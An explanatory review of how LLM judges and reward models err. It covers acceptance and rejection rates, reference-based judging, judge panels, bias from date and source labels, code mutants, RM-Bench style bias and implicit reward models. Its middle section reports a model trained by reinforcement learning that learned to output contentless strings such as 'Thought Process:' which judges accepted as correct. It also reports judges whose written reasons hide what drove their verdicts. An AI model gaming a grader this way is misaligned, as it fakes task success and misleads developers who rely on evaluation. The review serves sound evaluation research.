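An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/(1-n)$, which here is $0.85/0.65$, or about 1.31. This is weak evidence. It raises the chance that an answer is right from 75% to just under 80% on the first set, and from 35% to 41% on the second. The judge's acceptances are slightly informative even on the first set, where the judge is less accurate than accepting every answer (72.5% against 75%). Its rejections are a poor reason to discard the strong model's answers, since more than half of those it rejects are right.

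Asking the same judge again could help if its errors were independent. Three acceptances in a row would then multiply the odds by 2.24 and raise the 35% to 55%. But a judge that accepts a wrong answer because the argument looks plausible will probably accept it again for the same reason.

Overall accuracy can hide a low true negative rate completely. Judge A accepts 95% of right answers but rejects only 35% of wrong ones, while judge B is right 89% of the time on both. On a test set where 90% of the answers are right, the two have the same accuracy:

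| | Accuracy, 90% of answers right | Accuracy, 35% of answers right | Accepted answers that are right, 35% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 89% | 56% | 44% |
| Judge B | 89% | 89% | 81% |

The judges' accuracy on easy questions gives no reason to prefer B. Their accuracy differs only on questions the model often gets wrong, where a judge is most needed.

Both rates vary with what is being judged. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and natural-language reasoning. The judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems, and they caught weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors. Judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging, but the strength of this correlation depended on the difficulty of the problems.

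A judge can therefore become less useful as the answering model improves. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right answers from either of two models, but rejects 80% of the weak model's errors and only 35% of the strong model's. If the weak model is right 35% of the time, about 70% of the answers the judge accepts are right, twice the share before judging. If the strong model is right 75% of the time, about 80% of its accepted answers are right, a gain of only five percentage points. A developer who validated the judge on the weak model's answers would expect it to help far more with the strong model's answers than it does.

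### Judges that see the correct answer

A judge that is given the correct answer only has to compare the response with it, and is usually much more accurate. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a narrow form of this reference-based judging to mark responses to 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5 reads each response and decides only whether its final answer is equivalent to the reference, so 1/2 matches 0.5. It isn't told which model wrote the response, and it ignores the quality of the reasoning. This leaves the judge few ways to make a mistake, but a response that reaches the right answer through a bad argument still passes.

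Such a judge can even catch errors in an automatic check. When building their pairs, Tan and colleagues found that the rule-based marking had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting. They had the small model GPT-4o-mini also mark the answers, and dropped those on which the two methods disagreed. Manual inspection confirmed that formatting caused the disagreements.

Small open models can do much of this work. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge received the question, the reference and another model's solution, and gave 64,824 verdicts per configuration. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, agreed with the automatic key on 89.55% of them while writing at most ten tokens per verdict. It agreed on 98.5% for GSM8K but only 79.5%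 for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue.

In about 60–65% of their errors, the three best judges accepted a wrong answer. This proportion understates their bias toward accepting answers if most of the answers were right, because the judges then had fewer wrong answers to accept. For example, if 80% were right, Phi-4's figures would imply that it accepted about a third of the wrong answers and rejected about 5% of the right ones.

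Some of these errors may come from the automatic marking used as the answer key, rather than from the judges. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, six judges scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, and several also scored almost exactly 88% on ARC-Easy. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the common sense that the task demands, but a judge that has been given the correct option needs little common sense to compare it with the chosen one. The judges' scores could also be this similar if the key is wrong on about a fifth of the answers. The automatic marking counts an answer as wrong whenever it can't extract a final choice from the text, so a judge that correctly accepts such an answer is marked as mistaken. Laddha and colleagues expect the marking to fail for only a small fraction of problems, but only independent marking of the disputed answers would show whether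 the judges or the key are wrong.

Letting judges reason before giving a verdict had mixed effects. In mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested with and without room to reason were more accurate when limited to a ten-token verdict. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Its extra errors were concentrated on solutions with partly sound reasoning and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the argument instead of checking the result against the reference. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

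*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) also tested reference-based judges, with newer models and much harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, compared each answer with the correct one. Each judge model used three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs. The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst reached 92.7%.

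Most of the labels behind that figure came from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became the label, and people decided only the remaining cases:

| Agreement among the 60 designs | Answers | Source of the label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 429 | the judges' verdict | 100% by definition |
| At least 90% | 124 | the judges' majority | 96.5% |
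| Below 90% | 47 | people | 64.4% |

The method would have produced an average accuracy of at least 90% even if every design had been wrong on all 47 answers that people decided. It counts a mistake shared by all the judges as a success. If the judges were unanimously wrong on 5% of the 429 answers, the true average would be about 93% instead of 96.5%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this weakens their findings about accuracy.

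The 64.4% isn't a good general estimate either, because it covers only answers on which the judges disagreed, so at least one judge had to be wrong on each. An unbiased figure would require people to label a random sample of all 600 answers. The experiment doesn't establish the high average, but it is plausible, because a reference-based judge mostly has to compare two answers, and unanimous mistakes on that task are probably uncommon.

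Reasoning effort made almost no difference when the judge had a reference answer, with 96.5% accuracy at the default setting and 96.4% at the low one. Without a reference, o3-mini gained ten points from more effort. This may be because a judge without a reference uses the effort to solve the problem, which a judge with a reference doesn't need to do.

### Moving the threshold

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that judges of similar accuracy made very different kinds of errors. Overall, 68% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers, but the share was 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 43% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On the 47 disputed answers, gpt-oss-120b was right 81% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 34%. The researchers suggest that this judge may favour answers from a related model, since another Gemini model wrote them all.

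The prompt changed the kind of error more than the number. With the shortest prompt, 81% of errors were wrong acceptances, and with the longest, 52%. Converted into counts, over 12,000 verdicts for each prompt, the results are:

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 330 | about 76 | 96.6% |
| Longest | about 249 | about 226 | 96.0% |

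The detailed prompt removed a quarter of the wrong acceptances and tripled the wrong rejections. It made the judges stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stricter judge may still be useful, for instance if accepting a wrong answer is harmful and the developer can easily generate another. But a study that uses one will report lower accuracy for the model it tests, even if the model's answers are the same.

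Weaker judges are easier to make too lenient or too strict. Laddha and colleagues added instructions about the judge's character to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was told to be lenient and give partial credit, because it accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it was told to be strict and allowed to reason, because it rejected more correct answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across six such instructions when it gave quick verdicts.

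### Panels of judges

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can correct individual mistakes, but how well this works depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of answers when their mistakes are independent and on 10% when they are all wrong on the same answers.

Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel agreed with the answer key on 89.61% of answers, 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, but needed three times as many verdicts. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 97%. In the simplest model that fits the figures, all three are wrong together on about 10.4% of answers, and each makes separate errors on well under 1%. The judges therefore made almost the same errors, even though they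 came from two model families and one was trained to reason at length. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since every good judge would disagree with the same wrong labels.

Debates among LLM judges were less accurate than single judges. In the debates that Laddha and colleagues ran, three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts over up to five rounds. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, reached 87.0%, slightly below the 87.8% that one copy scored alone. When the copies disagreed at the start, one that had been right was persuaded by the others' wrong arguments in 35–40% of cases. A debate among three different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. These judges all had the reference answer in their prompts, and the result might differ for judges that could each contribute separate knowledge.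 But in the test by Tan and colleagues, which gave judges no reference answer, a debate system called ChatEval got only 34% of the pairs right, less than GPT-4o scored with the plain prompt.

Panels do help when the judges err in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate how positive or toxic a sentence was, and compared the ratings with people's. Some models consistently rated too high and others too low. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from the human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Biases can cancel less when judges only mark answers right or wrong, particularly if most judges lean towards accepting.

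Disagreement among judges may be a more useful signal of correctness than their majority verdict. In the Humanity's Last Exam experiment, two designs that differed only in their models gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all answers and on 36.5% of the disputed ones. Someone with limited time to check answers could use two different models as judges and read only the answers they disagree on. This would catch many of the errors that only one of them makes. It would miss every wrong answer that both accept, and if errors overlap as heavily as the *SLMJury* panels suggest, those could be most of the remaining errors.

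## Judges when only the surface of an answer changes

If several judges accept the same wrong answers, they may be responding to the same features of the text. A surface cue is a feature that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct, such as tone, layout or a note about who wrote it. Comparing a judge's verdicts with known answers shows how often the judge is wrong, but not why. If researchers change one cue and keep everything else the same, any systematic change in the verdict must come from that cue.

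Changing only the surface of an answer can reveal a judge's mistakes without an answer key. If a judge prefers the first of two answers, then prefers the second when their labels are swapped, one of its verdicts must be wrong, provided one answer is better than the other. If this happens on 30 of 100 such pairs, at least 30 of the judge's 200 verdicts are wrong, so its accuracy over the two runs is at most 85%.

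### Source and date labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The prompt ended with an invented sentence about each answer. In one version, these sentences dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. In other versions, they attributed the answers to a human author, a human expert, an LLM or an unknown source. The judge returned the number of the answer it chose as better and a brief reason.

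On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other answer 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The paper calls this 30-point difference the verdict shift rate and defines it as the share of verdicts that change. The difference is actually a lower bound on that share, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Given these two percentages, anywhere from 30 to 86 of every 100 verdicts could have changed. GPT-4o shifted by 16 points on the stories, while Gemini shifted by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on the stories.

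Source labels had smaller effects. In all 12 comparisons among human, LLM and unknown sources, swapping the labels shifted verdicts by 3 to 22 points, favouring human over LLM and LLM over unknown. On ELI5, GPT-4o favoured an expert label over an unknown one by 18 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary human label. The paper concludes that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown.

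The individual selection rates fit that ranking less well. When the first story's source was unknown, Gemini chose the second story 21% of the time if it was labeled human-written and 47% of the time if it was labeled LLM-written. A preference for human authors should have produced the opposite pattern. Source labels clearly affect Gemini's verdicts, but perhaps not through a fixed ranking.

A follow-up paper, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the LitBench results for labels about the story's recency and the author's education. A shift is how far, in percentage points, swapping the labels moved verdicts toward the story marked as new or as written by an educated author.

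| Judge | Shift, date | Reasons mentioning date | Shift, education | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Gender labels produced shifts between about −6 and +4 points, with no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of how much of the other effects could be noise. Most of the date and education effects are far outside that range, but many of the source effects on ELI5 are within it.

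A judge can sometimes be right to use such a label. An explanation of genetics from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that can't check the facts could reasonably trust an expert more than a stranger. But anyone who controls the label can then change the verdict. Using the label is also harder to justify for the stories, where a date is weak evidence of quality and the average shift was larger than on ELI5 (23 points against 18).

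### Written reasons as a check on the verdict

People often read a judge's reasons to decide whether to trust its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the reasons mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead. In the follow-up, reasons mentioned the label 10% of the time on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. A reader would usually see an ordinary argument for the chosen answer, with no sign that swapping two labels might have reversed the choice.

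A judge mentioning the label isn't good evidence that it affected the verdict either. On ELI5, Gemma and Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by 0 and −3 points. They mentioned dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons, and swapping the date labels shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points.

These mention rates cover all of a judge's reasons, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. If a label changes 30 of 100 verdicts, even a judge that always disclosed the label's influence might mention it in only about 30% of its reasons. The mention rate among changed verdicts would be more useful, but neither paper reports it. Still, GPT-4o's rate of zero on ELI5 is far too low, because the date changed at least 30 verdicts there.

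The output format also matters because it listed the chosen answer before the reason, so a judge that followed this order gave its verdict before explaining it. The prompt asked why the chosen answer was better, not what influenced the choice. Judges that reason before the verdict might mention a label more often. But Marioriyad and colleagues cite a finding by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models also follow hints without acknowledging them.

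A judge's written reason is still useful if it contains a claim that someone can check. If a judge objects that step 4 divides by zero, a reader can look at step 4 and see whether the objection is right, regardless of what caused the verdict. A general remark that one answer is clearer can't be checked in this way. Running the judge again with the labels swapped or removed is a more direct way to find out whether a label affected the verdict than reading the judge's reasons.

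### Accepting answers with no content

Giving a judge a reference answer should make it harder to mislead, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a serious exception when a training run went wrong. They were training the small model Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer, and the small model earned a reward if the judge accepted the response.

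During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of its other responses were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

To see how common the fault was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten contentless responses to a range of judges. The ten were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, two openings like those above, and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers any question, so every acceptance is an error. The prompt for the general-purpose judges even told them to reject a response that was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the average acceptance rate over the ten responses on a multi-subject question set, a general reasoning set and three mathematics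 sets:

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 1983–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet rarely accepted contentless responses on the multi-subject set, but they did so much more often on some math benchmarks. Claude accepted more than a quarter of the contentless responses on MATH and AIME, and on MATH it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time. On GSM8K, o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 37.3% of the time.

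Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness because a test set made of genuine attempts contains few blank responses. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test for reference-based judges, yet it accepted a blank space as a correct answer for 89% of GSM8K questions.

Blocking the ten strings wouldn't solve the problem, because similar phrases also fool judges. A search for sentences close in meaning found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions. A rule that rejects any response without a final answer would be more general, though it might also reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

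### Why judges accept them

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves, find that their own solution matches the reference, and approve the response without properly considering it. They saw Claude 4 do this sometimes. If so, removing the question from the prompt should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, removing it cut the acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, where the questions are open-ended and a judge often needs to see them to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

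Asking the judge to reason before its verdict could make the problem worse, since it gives the judge room to solve the question. Adding both this reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. But on the multi-subject set, the same change lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3%, so the effect depends on the judge and the questions.

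Solving the question is a plausible reason that some large judges accept contentless responses, but probably not the only one. LLaMA3-70B's results don't fit this explanation well. It accepted more contentless responses on AIME than on GSM8K, although AIME problems are much harder to solve. The acceptance rate also doesn't simply rise with size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it was lowest for the smallest model, whose verdicts barely agreed with people's. It rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

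### Retraining the judge

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues addressed the fault by training judges on examples of it. They started from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added it to the set. A typical example is a sentence stating that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

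After training on all 180,000 examples, a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B accepted 0.1% of contentless responses on average across the five sets, and at most 2.9% for any one response on any one set. A larger version based on Qwen2.5-32B accepted 0.8% on average.

Most of this improvement came from training on the original 160,000 examples. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% on average, and an existing judge trained on those examples accepted 1.1%. Adding the new examples lowered the rate to 0.1%. They helped most on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, and had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The new 7B judge scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, compared with 95.0% for the existing one, and 84.4% on a harder version of the test, compared with 82.5%.

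Training a judge to verify answers can also make it more likely to accept answers with no content. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven open judges on 471 mathematics problems with 14 contentless patterns, including single symbols, gibberish and phrases that introduce reasoning. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is a small DeepSeek model trained further as a verifier. It was more accurate than the original model on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. It accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems, compared with 37% for the original.

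Some newer or more specialised judges did much better. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings. xVerify, a verifier with only half a billion parameters, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. These results suggest that the fault is avoidable, even in a small model. But Lyu and colleagues tested no commercial judges, so their results don't show whether the successors of GPT-4o and Claude 4 still have it.

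The prompt and the problems also seem to matter a lot. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time in this test but only 24% on MATH in the earlier one. A rate measured in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another, even for the same model and string.

### Small changes that break a program

The opposite experiment changes whether the answer is correct but leaves its surface almost the same. Code suits this well because replacing `i < n` with `i <= n` can break a program that otherwise looks the same. Researchers call the altered program a mutant.

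*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to compare two reference-free signals on HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems in several languages. One was an LLM judge's score. The other was the log-probability that a language model assigns to a program given the task, which can be computed for any program, whoever wrote it.

Judges, particularly larger ones, did well on model-written programs but could not tell correct programs from minimally altered versions. Log-probability did worse on model-written programs but was consistently higher for the correct program than for its altered version.

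This is partly because a program's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A program and its mutant are identical up to the altered token, so the log-probabilities of the earlier tokens cancel when we compare the two scores. If the model gives `<` a probability of 0.9 and `<=` 0.05, that token alone puts the correct program ahead by 2.9. Two programs written separately differ in many places, so nothing cancels, and one unusual but harmless variable name can lower a program's score as much as a real error.

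Log-probability may have had an unfair advantage, though. The correct programs were the benchmark's own solutions, which have been public for years. A model that saw them in training could assign them a higher probability than the altered, incorrect copies just because they are familiar. One way to check is to add a rewrite of each correct program that behaves the same way. If familiarity explains the result, the rewrite should not share the original's advantage over the incorrect copy.

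*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) built such sets of three from 332 correct Java and Python functions to test judges. The sets distinguish judges that notice errors from judges that object to any change. In the study, every judge significantly underestimated the correctness of human-written code. Judges also sometimes accepted incorrect functions because they didn't know that the surrounding program required the functions to use particular objects.

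Judges can also change their verdict on a program when its behaviour stays the same. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) varied only features such as variable names, comments and formatting, in five programming languages. They found that judges remained vulnerable to these changes even when prompted to write test cases before scoring, without running them.

Choosing among 64 model-written programs is closer to the situation where judges did well. The mutants are still relevant because a model can make the same kind of mistake in an otherwise sound program. Log-probability might reveal some of these mistakes, but only if the candidates are nearly identical, which separate attempts rarely are.

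### How often surface cues matter in ordinary use

These experiments all measure how a particular change introduced by researchers affects verdicts. In ordinary use, the number of verdicts a cue changes also depends on how often the cue differs between the answers being compared. If source labels differ in 5% of comparisons and change 30% of those verdicts, they change 1.5% of verdicts overall. Developers can avoid this effect by leaving the labels out of the prompt.

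Lyu and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B writes contentless answers without being trained to. Of its 174,760 responses to mathematics problems, 19 matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Accepting all 19 would barely have changed a judge's estimate of the model's accuracy. In the collapsed training run, however, the model wrote almost nothing but contentless answers, so accepting them made nearly every verdict wrong.

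Length and formatting differ in almost every real comparison, so even a small preference for them among judges could affect many verdicts. Their effect is harder to isolate in everyday data because a longer answer may also be a better one. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested 13 judges, including reward models, in realistic code completion, chat and editing. Even the best agreed with developers' preferences only 6–18% more than random choice would. This shows substantial disagreement in ordinary work, but not how much any one cue contributed to it, and developers' preferences aren't the same as correctness. To measure how often a cue changes the verdict, researchers would need to take a random sample of real comparisons, alter only that cue in each one, and run the judge again.

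## Reward models when style and correctness conflict

A preference loss rewards any feature that predicts people's choices, so a reward model can easily learn to favour long, well-formatted answers. Measuring how often this leads it to score a wrong answer above a right one requires varying style and correctness separately, which the benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was built to do.

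One example is a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one-sentence answer, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48 with the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a much larger change than the error caused.

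### Nine pairings from one question

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o several times on each problem, then used known answers and software tests to pick one right and one wrong answer. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. The safety pairs contrast an appropriate response with a needless refusal or a harmful answer, so they mostly test something other than correctness.

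GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The researchers had GPT-4o strip out the formatting, which gave a second version, and then summarise the result, which gave a third. Each prompt therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which form nine pairs:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
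|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Right, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard split, the wrong answer is always longer or more formatted than the right one. In the easy split, the right answer is longer or more formatted, and in the normal split the two answers have the same style. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score, so random guessing would give 50%. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three splits.

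The difference in style is much larger in chat than in code. In chat, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the Markdown wrong answers average 489. In code, the averages are 503 and 658.

### Scores in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, including these five:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
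| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models, but this is Skywork's accuracy on the hard split. Skywork's overall average was 70.1%, the highest of any model. Its 95.7% in the safety domain raised that average considerably; over the other three domains, it averaged 61.5%. Its hard-split accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so choosing the lower-scored answer would have been right about 70% of the time.

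The last two models in the table have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM-Qwen2-7B favours longer and more formatted answers, while SOLAR does somewhat better when the right answer is plainer. A high score on the hard split can therefore reflect a bias towards plain answers, and only comparing all three splits can rule this out.

A separate correctness score doesn't solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

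### Rewards computed from token probabilities

The form of a reward model also affects which features it relies on. An explicit reward model is the standard kind, in which an extra layer produces the score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is the change in an answer's log-probability during training:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes an answer ten times as probable, its reward is 0.23. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the preference loss to this reward, so any language model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model.

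*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately than explicit ones trained on the same data. One proposed explanation was that an implicit model has to make a correct answer more probable in order to give it a higher reward, so it might have to learn to solve problems as well as check solutions.

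An implicit reward model can provably learn to recognize correct answers without becoming good at writing them. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if its probability of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.23, that factor is about ten. A model that originally solved a problem once in a billion attempts could therefore become a perfect verifier while still solving it at most once in a hundred million.

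The proof constructs such a model but doesn't show that training would find it. The researchers tested whether it would, using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A one-billion-parameter implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but never produced a valid route when asked to write one. An explicit reward model told them apart 98.0% of the time.

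Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit models to their sensitivity to wording. Training an explicit model on an answer raises the scores of other answers with similar internal states, which tend to have similar meanings. When an implicit model is trained on an answer, the probabilities of particular tokens rise, which can lower the probabilities of other words that would fit in the same place. The effect resembles surface-form competition, in which "USA" and "United States" compete for a fixed total probability.

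In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to favour certain words, which made them prefer disagreement once the wording changed.

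The results on realistic data are less one-sided. These are averages over six language models with one to eight billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat preferences | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat preferences | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
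| Mathematics | New answers of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The clearest evidence that implicit models depend on wording comes from the different mathematics set, where their accuracy fell to chance. The paraphrases and translations of chat answers are weaker evidence. Explicit models remained more accurate on them, but the rewording lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points and that of implicit models by only 4.4. Implicit models trained on chat were also ten points better than explicit ones at judging mathematics and code.

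That last result may explain why RM-Bench seems to contradict the paper. RM-Bench compared models of both kinds that other researchers had trained on the same four preference datasets, and the implicit ones were 2 to 5 points more accurate. Half of the benchmark's domains are mathematics and code, which probably differ a lot from the training data. Without dividing by the reference probability, the implicit models did worse than the explicit ones in all four cases, presumably because an answer's raw probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its wording is.

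### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which could help them judge more than style, but developers usually train and test them only on the final verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the reasons. In its introductory example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and the model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points.

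They compared each model's reasons with a reference explanation of why one answer was better. A right verdict counted as spurious if its reasons missed the decisive difference. The results on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human preferences and comments, included:

| Generative reward model | Right verdicts | Spurious share of right verdicts | Right verdicts with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
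| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

RRM-32B, a model specially trained to judge, was right as often as the general-purpose Qwen3-14B, but about 44% of its verdicts were right for unsound reasons, compared with about 30% of Qwen3-14B's. This difference affected the results when Lai and colleagues used each model to train a smaller one. Rewards rose in both cases, but the model trained with RRM-32B's verdicts got much worse on independent tests, while the other kept improving.

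The exact percentages depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations from the human comments and also graded the reasons. Its own 5.6% figure therefore partly measures its agreement with itself. The grading instructions also reject vague reasons, and the grader may reject a valid reason that the reference doesn't mention. People repeated the grading for 53 of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts and mostly agreed with Gemini (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this was a small check on a single model. As in the experiments with date and source labels, a judge's written reasons also may not reveal what determined its verdict.

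Training on verdicts alone can make a model's reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the spurious share from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues then rewarded the model only if its verdict was right and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, found that its reasons matched the reference. Accuracy rose to 76.3% and the spurious share fell to 29.2%.

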